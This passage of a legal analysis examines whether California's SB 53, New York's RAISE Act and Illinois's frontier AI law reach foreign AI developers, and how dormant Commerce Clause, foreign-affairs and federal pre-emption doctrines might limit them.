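A court is therefore most likely to adopt the developer-link reading and take a broad view of what counts as a link. This reading fits the company-wide framework better than the model-link reading does, and it fits the court's decisions better than the no-link reading does. But none of the four cases concerned a disclosure law about public safety, and a court that gave more weight to the statute's plain words or the scale of the danger could still adopt the no-link reading.

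### Four foreign developers

Suppose four foreign companies have each trained a model above the compute threshold and had $2 billion in worldwide revenue last year. All four are large frontier developers if foreign revenue counts.

| Developer | No-link reading | Developer-link reading | Model-link reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no US presence, sells only in Asia and blocks American users | All duties | None | None |
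| Sells one model to Californians and another only in Europe | All duties, for both models | All duties, for both models | Duties for the model sold in California |
| Earns nothing in California but publishes open weights that Californians download | All duties | Depends on what counts as a link | Duties for the downloaded model |
| Has a research office in Palo Alto but sells only in Asia | All duties | Probably all, if the office works on its frontier models | Duties for any model its staff use in California |

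Whether SB 53 covers the company with no US presence depends on whether the law requires a link to California. A few Californians might evade the company's block by disguising their location, but their use would be a poor reason to find a link, because the company has tried to keep them out. If one of its models caused a disaster in California, the state would have a stronger argument for requiring an incident report. It is less clear that the disaster would also create a duty to have published a framework beforehand.

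The company that sells to Californians is the clearest case, because SB 53 binds it under all three readings. The readings differ only on its European model. Under the developer-link reading, the company's framework must cover that model, and the company must publish a transparency report when it releases the model in Europe. Under the model-link reading, the company could limit its exposure by offering Californians only its older models, but this would make no difference under the other two.

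For open-weight models, a developer-link test may be narrower than a model-link test, contrary to the usual assumption. The model is available in California, so the model-link reading covers it, but the developer may have no office, employees or customers there, and free downloads might not meet the tax agency's test. If a court instead chose a link that suited SB 53's purpose, as *Ward* suggests it should, it would probably give weight to the release of a powerful model to Californians, even though nobody paid for it.

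The developer of an open-weight model also cannot easily leave California. It can remove the files from its website, but people who downloaded them can keep using the model and pass copies to others. The act does not specify whether an old release still connects the developer to California. A court might reasonably conclude that it does for incidents involving that model, but hesitate to require a framework covering new models the company releases only in Asia.

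For the company with an office in Palo Alto, the type of research matters more than the number of researchers. If the researchers there help train a frontier model, part of the activity that creates the risk happens in California, and the developer-link reading should cover the company. The link is weaker if they only study chip design. Oracle also made its decision about overtime in California, but that did not bring work in other states under the unfair competition law, because the law did not prohibit the decision itself.

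Whistleblower protection does not depend on that distinction in the same way. Any employee of the Palo Alto office who is responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents should have the act's protection under all three readings. Closing the office would end that employment, but the company would still have trained an existing model partly in California.

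## New York's RAISE Act: the same revenue test with a territorial clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies SB 53's compute and revenue tests almost word for word but expressly applies only to frontier models with a connection to New York. A foreign company that meets both tests therefore has no obligations under the Act if none of its frontier models has that connection.

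### From training cost to revenue

Both chambers of the legislature passed the first version in June 2025, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. That version measured developers by what they spent on training. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a frontier model had to take more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing power. A "large developer" had spent more than $5 million training at least one frontier model and more than $100 million on training overall. A model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, also counted as a frontier model.

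Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*. She objected in her approval memo that the bill dealt with large-scale models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, adopted California's threshold of $500 million in gross revenue, including affiliates' revenue, and removed training cost and distillation from the definition of a frontier model.

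The change could add some foreign developers and remove others. The table assumes that each developer's models have a link to New York.

| Foreign developer | June 2025 version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Spent $150 million on a model above 10^26 operations; group revenue of $200 million | Large developer | Frontier developer with lighter duties |
| Spent $90 million on a model above 10^26 operations; group revenue of $2 billion | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
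| Spent $6 million on each of 20 distilled models, all below 10^26 operations; group revenue of $2 billion | Large developer | Not covered |

DeepSeek in 2025 resembled the first developer, with plenty of money for chips and very little revenue. One expensive training run above the compute threshold would have made it a large developer under the old test, but the new test also requires enough revenue. The act's first revenue year is 2026, when DeepSeek and High-Flyer together probably exceed $500 million, so the change may make no difference to DeepSeek. It would still help a younger laboratory with rich investors and few customers.

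The second developer pays little for computing. At the chip speed assumed earlier for Alibaba, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. A developer that paid less than about $1.44 per chip-hour would spend under $100 million, so the original bill would not have covered it. The amended act covers it regardless of what it paid.

Removing distillation probably matters most to foreign developers, because few of them have the chips for a training run above 10^26 operations. The old wording appears to have covered a model that a Chinese company distilled from an American one. The amended act covers such a model only if the Chinese company itself used more than 10^26 operations to train it.

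### What links a model to New York

Section 1425 limits the act to frontier models that are wholly or partly "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York (New York State Senate, 2026). The original bill had a similar clause, so the limit predates the amendments that copied California's wording.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. California's legislators so had an example of a territorial clause in a frontier AI bill, though there is no sign that they considered it. The absence of such a clause from SB 53 is only weak support for applying the law without any link to California.

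Any one of the three verbs in section 1425 is enough, and the activity need only take place "in part" in New York. The act does not define "developed". Training a model on chips in an upstate data centre clearly counts. Designing its reinforcement learning tasks in a Manhattan office probably counts too, even if all the chips are in France. The clause sets no minimum, so one engineer working from home in Buffalo could be enough. A court might disregard such a small contribution, but the text contains no exception for it.

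Keeping a copy of the weights on a New York server is a weaker connection to the state. Section 1425 does not mention storage, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk lists storage separately from development, referring to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. This suggests that storage is not a form of development.

The RAISE Act defines "deploy" as California does, in terms of giving a third party access to the model. The natural reading is that a developer deploys a model in New York when people there can access it, wherever the servers are. On that reading, a French company that sells access to a bank on Wall Street, or lets New Yorkers sign up for its chatbot, has deployed its model in New York.

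The company could probably avoid this by blocking New Yorkers, even if a few disguised their location. Providing a model to a New York laboratory purely for testing is not deployment either, since the definition excludes access mainly for development or evaluation. But if the laboratory runs the model on its own computers, the model may be "operating" in the state.

The act does not define "operating", but the term clearly covers running a model on servers in New York, including an unreleased model that only the developer's staff use. An AI agent that runs in Singapore but logs in to a company's computers in New York and changes files there is harder to classify. The words "in part" give the state a reasonable argument that the agent operates in both places.

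### When someone else runs an open-weight model

A developer that posts a model's weights on a public website without restrictions has probably deployed the model in New York, because New Yorkers can download it. It does not need to advertise or earn anything there. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. If it used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, publishing the weights would give the model a link to New York.

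Suppose instead that a Chinese developer blocks American visitors and forbids use of its model in the United States. Someone else copies the weights to another website, and a bank in Manhattan runs the model on its own servers. The model is then running in New York even though the developer never offered it there.

The wording of section 1425 favours applying the act because it covers models "operating" in New York without specifying who must operate them. Section 1428, which requires large frontier developers to register, instead prohibits a developer from developing, deploying or operating a model in New York without a disclosure statement. The legislature could have made section 1425 depend on the developer's conduct in the same way.

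Because the two sections use the same three verbs, a court could also read them together and conclude that both concern what the developer does. "Operating" would still have a purpose on this reading, since it would cover a developer's internal use of an unreleased model in New York. Under the broader reading, a single download by a stranger could bring a company under the act even if the company had done everything it could to stay out.

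Some duties would also fit this developer badly. A transparency report is due no later than a new model's deployment, and a developer that released the model in China two years earlier cannot meet that deadline. It could still publish a framework and report incidents.

Law firms have described the act's scope differently. Davis Polk (2026) describes it as applying to developers who themselves "develop, deploy, or operate" frontier models in New York. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws more broadly, as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. Accessibility to users in the state is close to what "deployed" means in New York, but SB 53 does not mention access by people in California.

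A court would probably look for a way to spare a developer that had really tried to keep its model out of New York, but one that published its weights to everyone and merely had no American customers would have a much weaker defence.

The bank would not take on the developer's duties, because it did not train the model. Section 1427 lets a large frontier developer argue that someone else was responsible for harm from an incident, but that argument does not excuse the developer from publishing a framework or filing a report.

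### One model in New York and another abroad

The RAISE Act's definition of a large frontier developer does not limit where revenue must arise. If a Korean company earns $3 billion a year, $5 million of it from New York, the test therefore appears to count the full $3 billion. The reasons for counting worldwide revenue in California apply here too. New York's law adds another reason, which is that section 1425 already covers the link to the state, so the revenue test does not have to.

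The company trained both models in Korea. It sells Model A to New Yorkers and keeps Model B in Korea. Its obligations under the RAISE Act depend on how much compute it used to train each model and on whether Model B has any link to New York.

| Model A, sold in New York | Model B, not offered there | Duties in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | For Model A only |
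| Below 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Probably none |
| Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations; New York staff helped train it | For both models |
| Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations; runs in a New York data centre for Korean users | For both models |

If both models are above the threshold, the company must publish a framework that covers Model A, issue transparency reports on new versions of Model A, and send New York summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using Model A internally. As in California, the framework requirement refers to all of the developer's frontier models, but section 1425 exempts Model B from the whole act. The company can therefore leave its most capable model out of the framework by keeping it in Seoul.

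The result is less certain when only Model B is above the threshold. Model B makes the company a frontier developer, but the RAISE Act does not apply to that model. Model A is not a frontier model, so the duties have no model to cover. SB 53 could work differently, because a court that required only a link between the developer and California might find one in California sales of Model A.

New York's clause may make the act easier to defend in court, but it also leaves a gap in reporting. Suppose a thief steals Model B and uses it to attack a hospital in Rochester. If the thief runs the model on servers in New York, it is operating in the state on the broad reading, and the company would have 72 hours to report the incident. If the servers are in Europe, the state would have to argue that a model operates wherever the attack takes effect. If that argument failed, the company would not have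 to report the incident to New York.

### The disclosure statement and the public list

SB 53 has no equivalent of New York's section 1428. From 1 January 2027, that section will require a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the act before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

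The statement lists the developer's business names, its main address, the address of each New York office, and three contacts for official inquiries. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or any of the information changes materially.

The ownership rules require more disclosure from private companies than from publicly traded ones. If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent, and anyone who did so in the previous five years. If the owner or parent is publicly traded, the threshold for current owners is 50 percent, and the statement does not have to name former ones.

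Based on the shareholdings known so far, DeepSeek would have to name Liang Wenfeng and the new investors' joint vehicle. It would have to name Tencent and CATL only if their interests from the two funding rounds reached 5 percent. Alibaba, a listed company, might have no shareholder to name, but if an Alibaba subsidiary had trained the model, it would have to name Alibaba as its parent.

The act requires developers to share the cost of administration "pro rata" but doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue. If administration cost $5 million a year and ten developers paid equally, each would owe $500,000.

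A developer that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, after notice and a hearing. It must also pay an amount equal to its unpaid share.

The Attorney General may be able to seek more. If a large frontier developer fails to transmit a required document, section 1427 allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The disclosure statement appears to be such a document.

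The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The act excludes the contacts' details from the list but does not expressly exclude the owners' names. The list could also help California, because the two states' definitions match. A foreign company that files in effect accepts that it has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and that its group earned more than $500 million in the previous year. California's Attorney General could use the filing as evidence of both points. A company's absence from the list is weaker evidence, since the company may have no model in New York.

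### The Department of Financial Services' role

The Department of Financial Services administers the act through a new office. Spangler reported the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027.

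EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) identifies the office as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. It also reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November.

Under section 1429, the office may adopt rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements. It could, for example, define "operating" or explain when the developer of an open-weight model must register. No California agency has a similar power under SB 53.

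The registration form could matter as much as any rule, because the disclosure statement must contain whatever information the office requires. If the office used the form to collect training compute and worldwide revenue, New York would receive figures that neither state's act requires a developer to publish.

### Who counts as a "person"

Only a "person" can be a frontier developer, and New York defines "person" while California does not. New York's definition lists individuals, partnerships, companies and similar bodies, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" implies that everything on the list is nongovernmental.

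A laboratory that is part of a foreign government therefore has no duties under the act. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute would have a strong argument for exemption even if it trained a frontier model and offered it to New Yorkers. A state-owned company is a harder case. It is a company, but a court could decide that it does not count as nongovernmental because a government owns and runs it.

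Because an affiliate must be a person, a foreign government's own income cannot count towards the $500 million revenue threshold, although a state-owned oil company's revenue still could.

The reference to a group "acting in concert" could stop a company from avoiding the act by splitting a training run between two subsidiaries. New York could argue that the subsidiaries are a single person because they acted together, and add up their compute. California would have to make that argument without a supporting definition.

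New York also exempts its own accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models, but the exemption does not cover, for example, a private university in Tokyo.

### Illinois: the revenue test with a narrower territorial limit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier AI law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same revenue threshold as the California and New York laws, counts affiliates' revenue, and does not restrict where the revenue arises. Its definition of "person" is almost identical to New York's.

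Illinois put a territorial limit only in its disclosure section and did not copy section 1425. The disclosure section covers a large frontier developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". It applies from 1 January 2027 and requires annual renewal. The duties to publish a framework and undergo an independent audit, which begin in 2028, have no territorial limit.

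A foreign developer with no model in Illinois therefore does not have to file a disclosure statement, but the literal text still requires it to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Illinois could argue that the legislature deliberately applied the territorial limit to only one section. The developer could answer that the legislature copied the disclosure section from New York and the framework section from California without considering the difference.

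The audit makes this problem more serious than in California. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. A company that works entirely in Hangzhou would have to open its internal records to an outsider because of an Illinois statute.

Illinois's definition of a frontier developer is narrower in one respect, because it covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, whereas California and New York cover anyone who "has trained" one. A foreign company that trained a frontier model in 2026 and then stopped would remain a frontier developer in California and New York but could argue that it no longer is one in Illinois.

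## Can California demand disclosures about foreign operations? Barclays, Garamendi and National Pork Producers

A court will presume that the Legislature did not mean SB 53 to govern conduct abroad, but clear wording can overcome that presumption. Even then, the US Constitution limits how far a state may burden trade with other countries and bars it from interfering with the federal government's foreign policy. Congress can also displace SB 53 by passing a law, and some members have introduced a bill to do so.

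### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate commerce "with foreign Nations, and among the several States". The Supreme Court has long held that the clause also restricts the states, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this implied restriction the dormant Commerce Clause.

The dormant Commerce Clause mainly targets protectionism. California could not, for example, require safety frameworks only from developers based elsewhere. SB 53 applies the same compute and revenue tests to a company in San Francisco and one in Hangzhou, so it does not discriminate in this way.

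A law that treats everyone alike can still fail if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This balancing test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970), in which Arizona had tried to make a company pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has used the test against state AI bills such as New York's, arguing that they are unlikely to make people much safer. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, answers that this is a policy judgment for legislatures. Bullock adds that the Court in *Pike* distinguished safety laws because it had long accepted local regulation in that field. He expects the main frontier AI laws to survive such challenges.

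Bullock was writing about commerce among the states, and the Court protects foreign commerce more strictly. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the county had taxed shipping containers that Japanese companies owned and used only in international trade, and that Japan already taxed in full. The Court struck down the tax. It held that courts reviewing state taxes on foreign commerce must also ask whether the tax increases the risk that several governments will tax the same thing, and whether it prevents the United States from speaking "with one voice" in its trade relations.

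Multiple disclosure duties are less of a problem than multiple taxes. If two governments tax a container, its owner pays twice, but a developer facing two disclosure laws can often write one document for both. For example, Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which already calls for a safety framework for the most capable models. SB 53 would add to Mistral's paperwork but not double it. The one-voice question is harder, particularly if a developer's home government forbids a disclosure that California requires and then complains to the federal government.

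### Barclays: counting foreign income

California once treated a multinational group of related companies as one business and taxed a share of its worldwide income. That share was the average of the percentages of the group's payroll, property and sales that were in California. If a foreign group earned $4 billion worldwide and had 1 percent of its payroll, 2 percent of its property and 3 percent of its sales in the state, California would have taxed 2 percent of its income, or $80 million.

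The British bank Barclays led a group of more than 220 companies in some 60 countries. Two of them did business in California, and the state's Franchise Tax Board sought about $154,000 in additional tax from them for 1977. Barclays argued that the state's tax method imposed heavy paperwork on foreign groups, exposed them to double taxation and damaged American diplomacy. Foreign governments had protested for years, and Britain had passed a law allowing it to retaliate.

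The Supreme Court upheld the tax in *Barclays Bank PLC v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994). Justice Ginsburg, writing for the Court, noted that the board accepted reasonable approximations from foreign groups, which eased their reporting burden. The risk of double taxation did not invalidate the tax either, because other ways of dividing a multinational's income would not have eliminated that risk.

The one-voice argument failed because Congress had passed none of the many bills its members had introduced to ban California's method. Federal officials had criticised the method in letters and court briefs, but Ginsburg held that statements without the force of law could not invalidate a state practice that Congress had tolerated.

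The decision supports counting worldwide revenue under SB 53, since California may take a group's foreign business into account when it regulates the group's business in the state. An older tax case, *Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co. v. Grosjean* (1937), is even closer. Louisiana charged chains a yearly tax on each store in the state, and the rate rose from $10 to $550 per store with the number of stores the chain had anywhere. The grocery company A&P had roughly 100 stores in Louisiana and 15,000 in total. A divided Supreme Court upheld the tax, reasoning that belonging to a huge chain gave a Louisiana store advantages over its local competitors, and that Louisiana could consider the chain's size without taxing its stores elsewhere.

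SB 53's revenue test likewise counts a company's sales in Germany without regulating what it sells there or at what price. A constitutional objection to the threshold alone would therefore probably fail.

The duties the threshold triggers are easier to attack, because they do not vary with how much business a company does in California. Barclays paid tax only on California's share of its income, and A&P paid only for its Louisiana stores. Either company would have owed nothing if it had left the state. Under SB 53, a developer that earns 2 percent of its revenue in California must publish the same framework as one that earns all of its revenue there. On a literal reading, so must a developer that earns nothing there.

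California could require a safety framework that covers only the models people in the state can use. This is the nearest equivalent to apportionment in a disclosure law, since a framework can hardly be divided by percentage. New York's territorial clause has roughly this effect, and the model-link reading would produce it in California.

Congress has also declined so far to block state AI laws. In 2025 it dropped a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill, and a court could take this as the kind of tolerance that helped California in *Barclays*. But the inference is much weaker here, because by 1994 Congress had known for many years that foreign governments objected to California's tax method, whereas its debates on state AI laws have mostly concerned American companies.

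### Pork from Iowa and paintings in New York

SB 53 could change what a developer does in Paris or Hangzhou, because a company that has to describe its safety tests may decide to run better ones. The Supreme Court considered similar out-of-state effects in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned in-state sales of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in cages too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, and nearly all the pork they eat is produced outside the state, so the cost of compliance fell mostly on farmers in states such as Iowa.

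The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. They did not claim that California was favouring its own farmers. All nine justices rejected the producers' proposed rule. Justice Gorsuch explained that many ordinary state laws affect behaviour elsewhere, and that companies choosing to sell in a state must normally obey its laws. The producers also lost under the *Pike* test, but only by five votes to four, and the five disagreed about why.

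*Ross* helps California in any dispute with a developer that sells there. It helps less against one that doesn't, because the ban covered only pork sold in the state. A farmer could raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest in Texas. Gorsuch also distinguished *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), which concerned an Illinois takeover law that could have blocked a sale of shares between people outside Illinois who had no connection with the state. *Ross* left open the possibility that the Constitution forbids a state from directly regulating such a sale.

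The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California, had already applied that rule to California's Resale Royalty Act. The act gave artists 5 percent of the price when someone resold their work, if the sale took place in California or the seller lived there. Artists and their heirs sued Christie's, Sotheby's and eBay for unpaid royalties.

In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies, Inc.* (2015), the court struck down the part of the act that covered sales outside California by California residents. It gave the example of a Californian with a second home in New York who buys a sculpture there from a North Dakota artist and later sells it to a friend in New York. The act would have required a royalty even if the sculpture, the artist and the buyer had never had any connection with California. The court removed the words about residence but did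 not strike down the rule for sales in California on this ground.

*Ross* weakened the broad language in some of the decisions behind that ruling, but it did not reject the narrower rule about transactions wholly outside a state. In 2025, another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, relied on that rule to block a Minnesota law that controlled drug prices in sales outside Minnesota.

The seller in *Christie's* had a link to California. That is a problem for the developer-link reading of SB 53, because under that reading a company that sells one model in California would also owe duties for some events entirely abroad. The table covers a developer that sells Model A to Californians and Model B only in Japan, and then a developer with no link to California.

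| What California demands | Closest decision | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A framework that covers Model A | *Ross* | Valid |
| A framework that also covers Model B | *Ross* | Probably valid |
| A transparency report when the company releases Model B in Japan | *Christie's* | Uncertain |
| A penalty for skipping a promised test on Model B | *Christie's* | Doubtful |
| A framework from a developer with no link to California | *Edgar* and *Christie's* | Probably invalid |

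California can require the framework to cover Model B because the framework describes a company that does business in California, and describing Model B does not change the terms of its sale in Japan. Model B also poses some risk to Californians, since it could be stolen. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own safety practices, whereas California prescribed how pork farmers must house their pigs. The company could still complain that a farmer can keep a separate barn for pigs sold in California, while it cannot keep a separate framework for California.

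The transparency report requirement is more doubtful because a release in Japan triggers it, just as a sale in New York triggered the royalty. In California's favour, the requirement takes no money from the transaction, and the report can be as short as a page. A court that disliked both comparisons could avoid the constitutional question by reading "deploy" to mean deployment to someone in California.

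Penalising the company for skipping a promised test on Model B would come closest to controlling work abroad. In *Daniels Sharpsmart, Inc. v. Smith* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that California officials probably could not penalise a company for how it disposed of medical waste in other states, even though the waste came from California. Model B lacks even that connection to the state. The Attorney General might do better to sue over a false statement. If the company had told Californians that it tests every model but had skipped one, the state could punish the deception without claiming authority over testing in Japan.

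To regulate a developer with no link to California, the state would have to argue that the worldwide danger from frontier models is itself a link. No Supreme Court decision accepts that argument or clearly rules it out. If a court accepted it, every other state could regulate developers around the world too.

### How much would a territorial clause help?

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) suggests that New York's limit on which models its law covers could help the law survive a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. This is right about the *Christie's* problem, because New York's law would normally exempt Model B, which removes most of the doubtful rows from the table.

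The protection is incomplete if an unrelated party's copy of a model can bring its developer under the law. That developer could argue that it has no connection with New York, whatever the statute says about where the model is operating. A territorial clause also does little against a *Pike* challenge, because a company that sells in New York can still claim that the law's burden outweighs its benefits.

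SB 53's lack of an express requirement for a link to California is less dangerous to the act than it looks. If the act would be invalid as applied to one laboratory in Hangzhou, a court can refuse to enforce it against that laboratory, or read a link to California into the text, without striking down the whole act. Such a ruling would not help American developers with offices and customers in the state. The omission mainly creates uncertainty for foreign developers, who have to guess which developers a court would exempt.

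### Garamendi: disclosures that conflict with foreign policy

Even a developer with a clear link to California could raise a different objection, based on *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California lost that case, whose facts resemble a dispute over SB 53 more closely than those of any other Supreme Court decision.

Many European Jews bought life insurance before the Second World War. The Nazi government seized the proceeds of some policies, and after the war insurers refused to pay on others. In 1999 California required every insurer doing business in the state to disclose details of the policies that it or any related company, including parents, subsidiaries and affiliates, had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. An insurer that failed to comply would lose its California licence.

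The federal government was trying to settle the same claims through diplomacy. In 2000 President Clinton made an agreement with Germany under which its government and companies would put 10 billion marks into a foundation for victims of the Nazi era. An international commission would handle insurance claims, and insurers would negotiate with it over how much information to release. In return, the American government promised to discourage lawsuits and to use its "best efforts" to persuade states to respect the arrangement.

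The Court struck down California's law by five votes to four. Justice Souter acknowledged that the agreement did not expressly override state disclosure laws, but he found that the law conflicted clearly enough with the President's policy because California was using "an iron fist" where the President had chosen "kid gloves". The threat of sanctions gave the companies less reason to cooperate with the commission and made it harder for the President to keep the promises made to Germany.

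Ginsburg, who had written *Barclays*, dissented in *Garamendi*. No agreement mentioned state disclosure laws, and she thought the majority had relied too heavily on letters and testimony from officials. The two decisions are compatible, though only barely. Officials in *Barclays* had merely expressed a view about California's tax, whereas in *Garamendi* California's law interfered with formal agreements the President had made with foreign governments.

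Like the insurance law in Garamendi, SB 53 demands information about operations abroad and takes affiliates into account. However, it uses affiliates only to measure revenue and does not require a developer to disclose their activities. It also concerns future accidents that could harm Californians, an ordinary subject of state regulation, whereas Souter thought California had only a weak interest in policies sold in Europe decades earlier.

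The larger difference is that no federal agreement now promises foreign AI developers freedom from state disclosure laws. Litigants could still cite several existing policies. The December 2025 executive order on state AI laws declares a policy of American "global AI dominance" through light national regulation. A foreign developer could cite the order as evidence that the federal government wants fewer state rules. But American dominance is an odd basis for exempting foreign competitors, because applying SB 53 to American companies and not Chinese ones would burden the companies the President wants to help.

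Federal policy towards Chinese AI would not help much either. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for evaluations of Chinese models. A published safety framework from DeepSeek or Alibaba would give federal evaluators more information without loosening any export control.

Trade policy could be a bigger problem for California. In February 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose rules burden American technology companies. A European government could reply that California imposes its own rules on European developers. That would embarrass American negotiators, but it probably wouldn't be enough to invalidate SB 53 under *Barclays*, in which the Court upheld California's tax despite Britain's threat of retaliation.

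A new international agreement could change this. The United States, Britain and France might agree, for example, that developers would report dangerous incidents confidentially to their own governments, which would share the reports with one another. If the agreement depended on confidentiality, a California lawsuit to make a French developer publish its risk assessments would look much like *Garamendi*. The developer's argument would be weaker if the agreement merely encouraged countries to cooperate. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court described *Garamendi* and similar cases narrowly, as involving executive agreements to settle claims against foreign governments or citizens.

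The way California enforces SB 53 could also create a problem. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court stopped Oregon from applying an inheritance law that led its judges to assess whether communist governments respected property rights. SB 53 applies the same tests to every country, but if California argued that all Chinese companies are affiliates because the Chinese government controls them, it would be asking a state court to judge China's political system. California would avoid this risk if it relied on Liang Wenfeng's shares in DeepSeek and High-Flyer to show that those two companies are affiliates.

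Before *Garamendi* reached the Supreme Court, appeals courts disagreed on a separate question, whether a state denies a company due process by demanding information about business unconnected to the state. In *Gerling v. Gallagher* (2001), the Eleventh Circuit held that it does and struck down the reporting duties in a similar Florida law. The Ninth Circuit rejected the same due process challenge to California's law the following year, because California sought information only from companies that did business there. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment on foreign-policy grounds without resolving the disagreement. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would still help California against a developer that sells in the state, but not against one that has never dealt with anyone there.

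### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, any state law that conflicts with it. No federal statute now pre-empts SB 53, but the President and some members of Congress want one that would.

The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the executive order President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, asserts that state laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. Bullock explains that the order does not itself pre-empt state laws, because a president generally cannot cancel them by decree.

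A leaked draft of the order criticised SB 53 by name, but the final version mentioned only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock thought this change made federal action against SB 53 "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain". Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in 2026 that the California and New York laws could still be "prime targets".

The order also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026. The list was to include any laws that violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information, and opponents of SB 53 could try to argue that it fits this description. The part of the order most directly relevant to SB 53 gives the Federal Communications Commission 90 days after the list is published to begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. But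 the commission can pre-empt state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and those concern communications rather than AI safety.

On 24 April 2026, the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) says this appears to be the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not respond when asked whether the suit was part of the work under the order.

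The lawsuit over Colorado's AI Act offers little guidance on SB 53. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some efforts to promote diversity. SB 53 contains no such rules. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) reported that the federal complaint did not discuss the Colorado law's effects on other states and that the Commerce Department had not yet released its list.

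As of early December 2026, no Justice Department suit against SB 53 has been publicly reported. If the department did sue, it would have more reason to cite the law's burden on American developers than its burden on Chinese or French ones.

The order also threatens to withhold federal money from states, including part of a $42.45 billion programme for high-speed internet. This would not invalidate SB 53, but it could make a state reluctant to enforce its law. Bullock quotes the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who expect wealthy states such as California to forgo the money and keep their technology laws.

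Congress could settle the matter. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) circulated a draft that would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said in a Q&A that the draft would "federalize" the leading frontier safety laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois.

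Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues then turned the frontier safety part of the plan into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a single national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

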